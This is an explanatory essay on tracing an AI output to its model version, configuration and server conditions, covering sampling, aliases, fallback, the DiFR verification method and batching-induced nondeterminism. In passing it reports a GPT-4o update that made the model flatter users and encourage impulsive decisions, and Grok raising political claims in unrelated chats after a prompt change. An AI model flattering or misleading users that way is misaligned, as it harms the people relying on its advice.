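# Tracing an AI output to its model version, configuration and operating conditions, and what this does and does not explain

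## What produces an AI output, and the two questions investigators ask

Tracing an AI output, which may be text or an action such as issuing a refund or deleting a file, means finding out which model produced it, how the operator had set up the model, and what state the servers were in at the time. Companies do this after complaints and accidents. AI systems usually produce text with some deliberate randomness, so the same request can give a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next even when nothing is broken. An investigator can therefore know exactly which system produced an output without knowing why it produced that particular output.

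Most of the systems discussed here are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next.

### How a model produces text

The pieces, called tokens, may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The model's context is the set of tokens available to it at a given moment, in order. It includes the user's question, the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the system has fetched, and any part of the answer already generated. The model consists of weights, which are numbers that training sets and ordinary use doesn't change.

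At each step the model runs the context through many layers of arithmetic and arrives at a list of numbers, the hidden vector, which condenses whatever in the context bears on the next token. Every token in the vocabulary has a learned list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, plus a small learned correction, gives that token's score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-support assistant. The context is three tokens long ("refund", "order", "please"), the hidden vector has just two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and there are four candidates for the next token. The candidate `lookup_order` has the learned vector (2.0, 1.0), so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three candidates score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (Real software would split a name like `lookup_order` into several tokens, which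 makes no difference to the argument.)

Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator can usually choose. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it around. These are the toy assistant's probabilities at three temperatures:

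| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then makes a random draw, which engineers call sampling. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains the number. Suppose the draw is 0.75. At T = 1 it falls past the 0.637 belonging to `lookup_order`, and the assistant escalates the case. With the same draw, the assistant looks up the order at T = 0.5 and asks the customer to clarify at T = 2. The weights, context and draw are the same in all three runs, so the actions differ only because T changed.

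Commercial systems work in essentially this way. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how Claude models calculate a probability for each possible next word, discard the unlikely candidates, and sample at random from the rest. The random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that repeats its sequence if it starts from the same seed. Operators can instead always take the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, though even then the same request can give different outputs for numerical reasons.

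After selecting each token, the software appends it to the context and runs the whole calculation again, so an early difference changes the context for everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible continuations just twenty tokens long. Each draw rules out nearly all of those that remain. The same loop produces the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models generate before they answer.

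### The system around the model

A model on its own only turns a context into probabilities. Customers and employees use a larger system built around it. The system's operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions included in the context of every conversation. A retrieval step may also search a store of documents and add the results to the context. Tools let the system take actions, such as querying a database or issuing a credit. Filters check inputs and outputs. Ordinary program code, often called scaffolding, assembles the context and converts the model's text into actions, and servers run all of it.

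A fault in any of these parts can look, from outside, like a fault in the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt. The paper also describes a hypothetical support assistant that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. If the database rejects the query because it has received too many, the assistant gives generic advice, and the customer sees only that the assistant has become less helpful.

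The surrounding parts also make small differences in text matter more. In an ordinary chat, a different token often changes only the phrasing. But when scaffolding turns the text into a command, a few tokens determine whether the assistant looks up an order or hands the dispute to a human. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" on one run, and "active" or "pending" on another. Both queries run without error but return different sets of customers, which the system then uses in its next step.

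### What can change while the name stays the same

People who report a bad output usually give a product name. That is a weak identifier, because at least three things can change while the name stays the same.

One is the model version, meaning one exact set of weights in one numerical format. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, since launching it a year earlier, each involving new training. One update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late that Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Within a week, "GPT-4o" had meant the old weights, the new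 weights, the new weights with an amended prompt, and the old weights again, so a complaint about "GPT-4o last weekend" could refer to more than one of these. OpenAI has continued to change models without renaming them. It launched GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, adjusted its behaviour a few weeks later and then released a further new version under the same name, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*.

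One name can also cover several models at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the "GPT-6" option in ChatGPT's menu runs GPT-6 Sol at most effort settings and GPT-6 Astra at the highest. When users reach a usage limit, the conversation may continue on another model.

The second thing that can change is the system configuration, which covers everything the operator sets around the weights: the system prompt, tools, retrieval, filters, sampling settings and the rules that route requests to models. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped an efficiency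 measure meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning in the context. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. The company's API, through which developers reach the models directly, was unaffected.

Operating conditions are the third factor, and the hardest to see from outside. They are the circumstances of a run that nobody chose for that request: the hardware, the serving software, the server load, the other requests in the same batch and the contents of the caches. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is mostly about these conditions. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer contexts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but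 a routine load-balancing change made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, while others noticed nothing. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The bug most directly relevant to the sampling step was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. It could exclude the most probable token from sampling. In the toy example at T = 1, that would remove `lookup_order` and leave `escalate_case` with about 56% of the draws. The bug occurred only under certain conditions, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

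### What happened, and why this output

Investigators of an AI output ask two questions. The first is what happened, with which system and in which circumstances. A supported answer is a reconstruction, and it rests on the record, which is the data that somebody stored with or about the output. The second is why the system produced this output and not another. Answering it requires a causal explanation, which is a claim that the output, or its probability, would have been different if some named factor had been different.

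Official documents draw similar distinctions. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards institute's risk-management framework, treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support one another. Transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" a decision was made, and interpretability covers "why". NIST's "why" is broader than an investigator's because it includes what a decision means to the user as well as what produced it. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the investigator's distinction. Ezell and colleagues report that the draft asked companies to give authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and separately a root cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not yet explained how to carry out that analysis or what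 information to use.

Investigators can answer the first question well and still be unable to answer the second. With GPT-4o, OpenAI knew which update was live, on which days, and what had gone into its training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Even so, its "early assessment" was only that the changes "may have played a part" in combination, with the ratings likely amplifying the shift. The company had the weights, the training history and every reason to find out, so missing records are unlikely to explain its caution. In other cases, the evidence is missing. Ezell and colleagues examine a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have exposed confidential data. The public advisories described what happened but omitted the logs and reasoning text that might have shown why the assistant complied.

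Causal findings often concern a rate rather than a single output. Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt and re-ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation linked the line about length to a 3% drop in performance for two models, and the company withdrew that line. This is decent evidence that the line lowered performance on average, but it doesn't establish whether the line caused a particular bad edit on 18 April, which might have been just as bad without it.

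Random sampling makes a single output even harder to explain. In the toy example at T = 1, `deny_request` has a probability of 0.019, so a system that is working correctly refuses about one customer in fifty. A complete record of one such refusal would include the scores, the temperature and the random draw. It would show how the token was selected, but not why the model gave a refusal any appreciable probability, which is probably what the customer wants to know.

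### An invented case

In an invented case, an insurer runs a chat assistant on its website. A customer asks how long she has to file a claim, and the assistant replies that she has 30 days, but her policy allows 60. When the insurer looks into her complaint, it finds that the documents the retrieval step had placed in the context included an outdated leaflet with the old 30-day limit.

The insurer first has to establish which model version produced the output, what the system prompt contained that day, which documents the retrieval step fetched and in what order, what the sampling settings were, and whether anything unusual was happening on the servers. All of this can in principle be recovered if somebody kept the records.

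Why the model wrote "30" is a separate question. The error is only one or two tokens long, and several things could have produced it. The model may have taken the figure from the leaflet. Its weights may favour "30 days" whenever the subject is a deadline, because the phrase is common in its training text. Or "60" may have been the more likely token, and sampling happened to pick "30". The leaflet was in the context, which makes it the obvious explanation, but the model might have given the same reply without it.

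## Which model answered, and in what configuration

The insurer in the invented case must first find out which model wrote "30 days". Its logs probably contain a model name, because every request its software sends to the model's provider must include one. Some names always refer to the same weights, but they can look exactly like names that don't.

### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own name. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect from one snapshot to another. For example, OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias for a recent model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released it on 28 May 2026 and redirected it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A log entry containing only `chat-latest` could therefore refer to any of four snapshots, and the investigator needs the time of the request to identify which one.

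Anthropic used to put a date in the names of its snapshots. `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated one. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* says that Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, so during that week even an exact timestamp could leave doubt about which snapshot answered. Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, though it looks like the older alias. An undated OpenAI name can also be either an alias or a snapshot. `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists `gpt-6-astra` as that model's only snapshot.

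Even a snapshot name fixes only the weights. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its name stays the same, and tells customers that such changes are the most likely reason a stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI made such a change in September 2026, when it fixed an image-encoding bug three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The bug had made both models worse at understanding pictures. If an assistant misread a scanned invoice just before the fix, re-running the request under the same model name a week later would test a different system.

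Providers also retire snapshots, and once a provider shuts down a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists many models due to shut down in 2026. One reader noticed that the list included `gpt-4-turbo` but not `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09`, the snapshot behind that alias, and asked whether the snapshot would be shut down too.

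### Fine-tuned and lower-precision copies

Customers can often train a provider's model further on their own examples, a process called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model has different weights from the original, so a log that names only the original misidentifies the model that ran. If the insurer had fine-tuned its assistant on old correspondence about claims, the 30-day limit could have come from that correspondence. Fine-tuned models also depend on the provider keeping the original in service. The list of 2026 shutdowns includes fine-tuned versions of several OpenAI models.

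A copy can also differ in precision. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, known as quantisation, cuts the memory they need to a half or a quarter and makes the model cheaper to run, but somewhat less accurate. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so many companies serve the same model under the same name, and they may choose different precisions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies serving Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On some of these services, the model's tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. The measure was coarse, and quantisation is only one possible reason for the gap.

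### Routers and fallback

A router is a program that chooses a model for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length. The router broke for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. During that time, users were judging "GPT-5" by answers from whichever model the broken router gave them.

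Fallback is a switch to another model after the first one fails or a filter blocks the request. Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers, separate programs that check requests and can block them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier blocks a request, the customer gets an ordinary response marked as a refusal, not an error message. The customer can also name a fallback model in advance. In an example from Anthropic, the customer's code requests Claude Fable 5 and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback, so Opus 4.8 can write the answer.

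The response contains a marker at the point where the switch happened. But according to a billing guide from Anthropic, later turns in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model, and those turns carry no marker. An investigator who looks for the marker only in the turn with the bad output could name the wrong model. This kind of fallback works only on Anthropic's own API, according to *Fallbacks*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote for users of its evaluation software. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms ignore the setting. The institute's software records which model served each response.

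### What would identify a model

The best identifier would be a cryptographic hash of the weights and the numerical format in which the server ran them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight changes the string. The hash alone isn't enough, because serving software can convert the weights to another format while loading them. For instance, Karvonen and colleagues ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits by changing a start-up option. The file on disk, and therefore its hash, would be the same for the 16-bit and 4-bit runs.

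Customers of closed models get the model's name and a few other fields. According to *Chat*, part of OpenAI's API reference, each response includes the model used and can also include the service tier that handled the request, which may differ from the one requested. In 2023 OpenAI added a `system_fingerprint`, a short code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings behind a response. It now marks that field as deprecated.

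The fingerprint was never a good way to identify weights. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explains that it changed whenever a customer changed the request's settings or OpenAI changed the numerical configuration of its servers, so a new fingerprint didn't necessarily mean a new model. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported sending four requests to `gpt-3.5-turbo` and getting one fingerprint three times and another once. A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee the same output either. In OpenAI's demonstration, five requests with the same seed, a temperature of zero and the same fingerprint produced four different texts.

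### Comparing outputs from outside

Someone who can't see the weights can still compare a model's outputs with earlier ones, or with those of a known model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the outputs of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

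The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". The fall could therefore reflect a different default guess rather than a loss of mathematical ability. They had a similar objection to the coding test, in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which counted as a failure. I think the criticism is right about ability, but it doesn't matter much for identifying which version answered.

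 The two versions plainly behaved differently, and that is enough to tell them apart.

Karvonen and colleagues describe two later methods that compare many outputs statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect texts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then count how many characters or tokens differ between pairs of texts, both within each collection and across the two. If the same model produced both collections, texts from different collections should differ no more than texts from the same one. Zhu and colleagues take one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then find where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. This test could not reliably tell an 8-bit copy from the original.

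### How DiFR works

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", removes most of the randomness instead of averaging over it. It uses the fact that sampling is deterministic once the scores and the seed are fixed. Many serving programs don't draw a point on a line, as the toy assistant did. They draw a separate random number $g_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and pick the token with the highest total:

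$$\text{chosen token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

As before, $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature. If the random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. The test then runs as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, numerical format, sampling settings and seed, and the provider generates some text.
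2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole output into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass. The copy always has the provider's own earlier tokens in its context, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
3. The verifier regenerates the random numbers from the seed and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked at each position.
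4. The verifier subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for the trusted copy's token. The gap is zero if the tokens match. The verifier caps very large gaps so that a few outliers don't dominate.
5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from correct runs on various kinds of hardware.

In the toy assistant at T = 1, suppose the seed gives `lookup_order` the random number 0.1 and `escalate_case` 0.9, and the other two tokens have much lower totals. Adding the random numbers to the scores gives totals of 2.6 and 2.25, so a correct run looks up the order. A provider running a rounded copy might get scores of 2.3 and 1.6 instead. The totals are then 2.4 and 2.5, and the assistant escalates the case. The verifier records a gap of 2.6 − 2.25 = 0.35. Batching and hardware can also cause small gaps in a correct run, so one mismatch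 is weak evidence that the provider ran a rounded copy.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models. The table gives their results for the hardest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each value is the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up scores worse than a batch from a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cache in the fourth column holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.

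| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

These figures cover every possible alarm threshold, including ones that would cause false alarms for many honest providers. On a stricter version of the measure, which allows false alarms on at most 1% of correct batches, the 300-token result for 4-bit weights falls from 0.999 to 0.977. On this measure, the temperature change is undetectable even with 10,000 tokens. The method detected it within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

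The method works better for auditing a service than for investigating a single reply. DiFR could show that the provider was running 4-bit weights that week, but the assistant's answer about the deadline might be only twenty tokens long, which would be weak evidence about that answer. A second version needs far less text. The provider saves a compressed sample of the model's internal numbers with the output, and the verifier compares it with the trusted copy's. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, with a value of 0.9997. But the provider has to save the sample when it generates the output, and a dishonest provider could write its own text and run the correct model over it afterwards.

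Both versions require the model's weights, so a customer can't apply them to GPT-6 or Claude, though OpenAI and Anthropic could internally. OpenAI also doesn't let customers set GPT-6 Astra's temperature or see its token probabilities, which rules out some simpler tests.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each one the same 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero, where the verifier doesn't need the seed. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template (the rules that turn a list of messages into one sequence of tokens) with an older system prompt. The test was meant to check the model, but this difference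 in context probably explained much of the divergence.

### The configuration, layer by layer

The system prompt is usually the easiest layer to check because it is ordinary text, but it may differ between a company's app and its API. Ezell and colleagues note that API requests may have no system prompt from the developer. They also describe a line that Anthropic added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt in September 2024, which told the model not to describe news from after its training cutoff as unverified or a rumour. A user who asked the app about recent news before and after that change could get different answers from the same weights.

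Tool definitions describe the available tools and the inputs they accept. They are part of the context, so they can affect an answer even if the model never uses a tool. They can also change during a conversation. Since 30 October 2026, customers of OpenAI's Agents API have been able to replace the tool list in an existing session. Changes to custom tools take effect the next time the software calls the model, and changes to built-in tools take effect by the next turn. A list saved at the start of a session may be out of date by the time something fails.

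Retrieval depends on the documents in the store when the search runs. If the insurer replaces the old leaflet and then repeats the customer's question, the search will return the new one and the problem will seem to have gone away. Missing information also matters, and Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming assistant that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding doesn't pass on all the error messages.

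Filters can change what the customer sees without changing what the model wrote. OpenAI's API has a code for responses where a filter has removed content, leaving only part of the output visible. Related models can also have different filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has safety classifiers and Mythos 5 does not.

Memory features add notes from earlier conversations to the context, so two customers who type the same question may not be giving the model the same input. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the software may replace earlier turns with something shorter, often a summary. Engineers call this compaction, and OpenAI's Agents API now does it in the background by default. Suppose the customer mentioned in her first message that she had an older type of policy, and the summary left this out.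 The transcript would show that she told the assistant, but the information would no longer be in the context when the assistant answered.

### Why the template is not the context

The insurer's code contains a prompt template, which might consist of fixed instructions followed by `{documents}`, `{history}` and `{question}`. The software fills in these placeholders for each request. An engineer who reads the template after the complaint can see that the assistant was supposed to receive relevant documents, but not that one of them was an outdated leaflet. The template also won't show whether the software shortened the history, or whether the search failed and left `{documents}` empty.

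Saving the completed template is much better, but the provider may still add to it. In the Llama audit, every service received the same prompts, but Cerebras and DeepInfra added an older system prompt before them. OpenAI's Agents API has an experimental option that periodically reminds the model of the current time. The full context is the sequence of tokens that reached the model, and a customer of a closed model usually can't see all of it. If the input token count reported with the response is much higher than the customer's own text and tool definitions would need, the provider has probably added something.

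### Two changes with known dates

If investigators know when each layer changed, they can check whether a problem began at the same time. OpenAI did this with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. The timing is good evidence that something in the update made the model more flattering, because the complaints followed the release and OpenAI still had the earlier version for comparison.

The date could not show which part of the update was responsible. In a statement that Ezell and colleagues quote, OpenAI said that it had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. Because the changes reached users together, we can't separate their effects using complaints from that weekend. Three changes that can each be present or absent make eight possible versions, and users had seen only two. As with Claude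 Code, the date also can't establish the cause of any single reply.

xAI's account of Grok's remarks about South Africa involves a smaller change. The company said that somebody had modified the system prompt of Grok's reply bot on X without authorisation early on 14 May 2025. According to the statement, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This link is more convincing than timing alone, because the subject of the instruction matches the subject of the strange replies.

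The statement described the instruction without quoting it, and it didn't identify the person responsible or their motive. It also left unclear why Grok raised the subject in conversations about other things. The new text may have included an instruction to do so, or the model may have applied a narrower instruction too widely. An investigator with both versions of the prompt could ask the same unrelated questions many times under each and count how often South Africa came up.

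## Why the same request can give different outputs

If the insurer sends the customer's question again with the same snapshot, settings and leaflet in the context, the assistant might write "60 days" this time. Sampling can cause this, but the answer can also change when the operator fixes the seed or sets the temperature to zero. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight common tasks, with settings that should have made every run the same. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

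### What a seed controls

The output of a single model call depends on the weights, the context, the sampling method, the random numbers and the details of the arithmetic. If all of these are the same, the output is the same. A seed fixes only the random numbers. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, it can't stop a web page or database row from changing or a tool from timing out, and it can't recreate the earlier conditions on a provider's servers. An engineer can deal with web pages and databases by saving what the tools returned and feeding it back in, but the server conditions are harder to repeat.

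If many requests on a server take random numbers from one shared sequence, the numbers each request gets depend on what the others have already used. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a solution in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang computes each request's random numbers from that request's own seed and adds them to the token scores, much as in the DiFR test. The same scores and seed then always give the same token, at any temperature.

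On most servers, though, the scores themselves are not quite the same from one run to the next.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. When a computer adds a very large number to a very small one, the small one can disappear. A standard example, in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, uses 10<sup>20</sup> (programmers write it as `1e20`):

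$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The two sums are equal in exact arithmetic. In the first line, the computer drops the 0.1 because it has no digits left for it after storing 10<sup>20</sup>. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added.

This example is from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The post also includes a short program that adds eight numbers whose true total is zero. Over 10,000 random orderings, the program produced 102 different totals, all within about 10<sup>−16</sup> of zero.

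Errors that small usually don't matter, but a model's scores come from long chains of such sums, and sometimes two tokens have nearly the same score. For example, a chip might keep only three significant digits. The insurer's model is about to write a number, at a temperature of zero. The score for "60" is the sum 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 98, which is exactly 2.8, and the score for "30" is 2.5. If the chip adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends up with 2, so the assistant writes "30". If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, rounds 100.8 to 101, and ends up with 3, so the assistant writes "60".

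The number then becomes part of the context for everything that follows, so the assistant might warn the customer that her deadline is close after "30" but tell her there is no hurry after "60". Real chips keep more digits than the one in this example, so they switch tokens this way only when the top two are nearly tied.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times on four open-weight models, alongside varying numbers of other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, while roughly 1% varied by as much as five points. Probabilities near zero or one barely changed, and nearly all the larger changes were in the middle of the range.

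The softmax formula explains this pattern. With only two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability $p$ by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, and that the results hardly depended on the model or the type of chip. They suggest that an engineer could therefore use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how sensitive an output is to rounding. If the insurer's model gave "30" a probability of 0.99, rounding almost certainly didn't decide the answer.

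Rounding can also change an output when the temperature is above zero and the seed is fixed. In the toy support assistant, a random draw between 0 and 0.637 selects `lookup_order`. A draw of 0.6365 falls in that range, but if rounding lowers the probability of `lookup_order` to 0.636, the same draw falls outside it and the assistant escalates the case instead.

### How other people's requests change the scores

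Some operations on a graphics chip (GPU) add numbers in whatever order its many processing cores finish, which is unpredictable. People often explain the changing order this way, but a language model normally uses none of these operations when it generates text. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that the explanation is mostly wrong for language models. The company multiplied the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

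What changes is the number of requests that the server is processing at once:

1. Requests arrive from many customers, and the server groups them into batches because this uses the chip much more efficiently. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. For each operation, the server runs a small program on the chip, called a kernel. With a large batch, there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do a whole sum by itself, from beginning to end.
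3. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do. The kernel may then split one long sum among several cores and add their partial results at the end.
4. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, so they can round differently.
5. The differences pass through the model's layers and slightly change the token scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, the other one may win.

Other customers' requests affect only how the chip organises the work, and no text passes from one customer's request to another's. If an engineer could send the server the same set of requests at the same moments, the scores would be the same, but a customer controls only her own request.

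Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The company got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where they gave Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

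Both are correct, so this difference was harmless. It also accounts for only a small part of the variety, since the 992 answers that agreed at token 103 must have split many more times after that. The company then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is very good evidence that batching caused the differences, because the company changed only the kernels.

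In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more varied requests. They generated 512-token answers to 350 requests one at a time, then sent the same requests to a busy server. The first few hundred tokens were typically the same, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further tokens in common. Tokens were compared by position, so one extra word near the beginning makes everything after it count as different, even if the two answers mean the same thing.

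The insurer's assistant wrote perhaps twenty tokens. An answer that short would probably be the same each time at a temperature of zero, even on an ordinary server. Identical output is much less likely from a programming assistant that writes thousands of tokens and acts on them.

### Caches, draft tokens and experts

Servers cache intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. They may also reuse the cache for another request that begins with the same text, or process a long prompt in pieces. Each of these can change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of software that processes tokens in blocks of 32. It needs four blocks for 128 new tokens. But if 80 of the tokens are already in the cache and the software handles them separately, it needs three blocks for those and two for the other 48, so the sums are divided up differently.

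So a customer's answer can depend very slightly on whether somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Speculative decoding is another way to save time. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The number of tokens the main model processes together varies, so the arithmetic varies too. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Vosti* that slightly different scores can also change whether the main model accepts a drafted token.

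Rounding can have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models. Each expert layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The 2025 paper *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* explains that a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the model selects. The token then passes through different weights, which can change the result by much more than the original rounding error.

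There is little evidence on how much more mixture-of-experts models vary. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a conventional model, Qwen3-8B, with a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on one prompt in five different batches. The first test produced two different answers from the conventional model and four from the mixture-of-experts model. Repeating the test five times produced one answer from the conventional model and two from the mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts model was at least as variable both times, but this was a single prompt, and the two models also differ in size.

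### What exact replay costs

Exact replay means running a request again with everything kept the same, so that it produces the same output. The insurer can't do this with a closed model because it doesn't control the servers. The provider could, if its software removed the effects of batching and caching.

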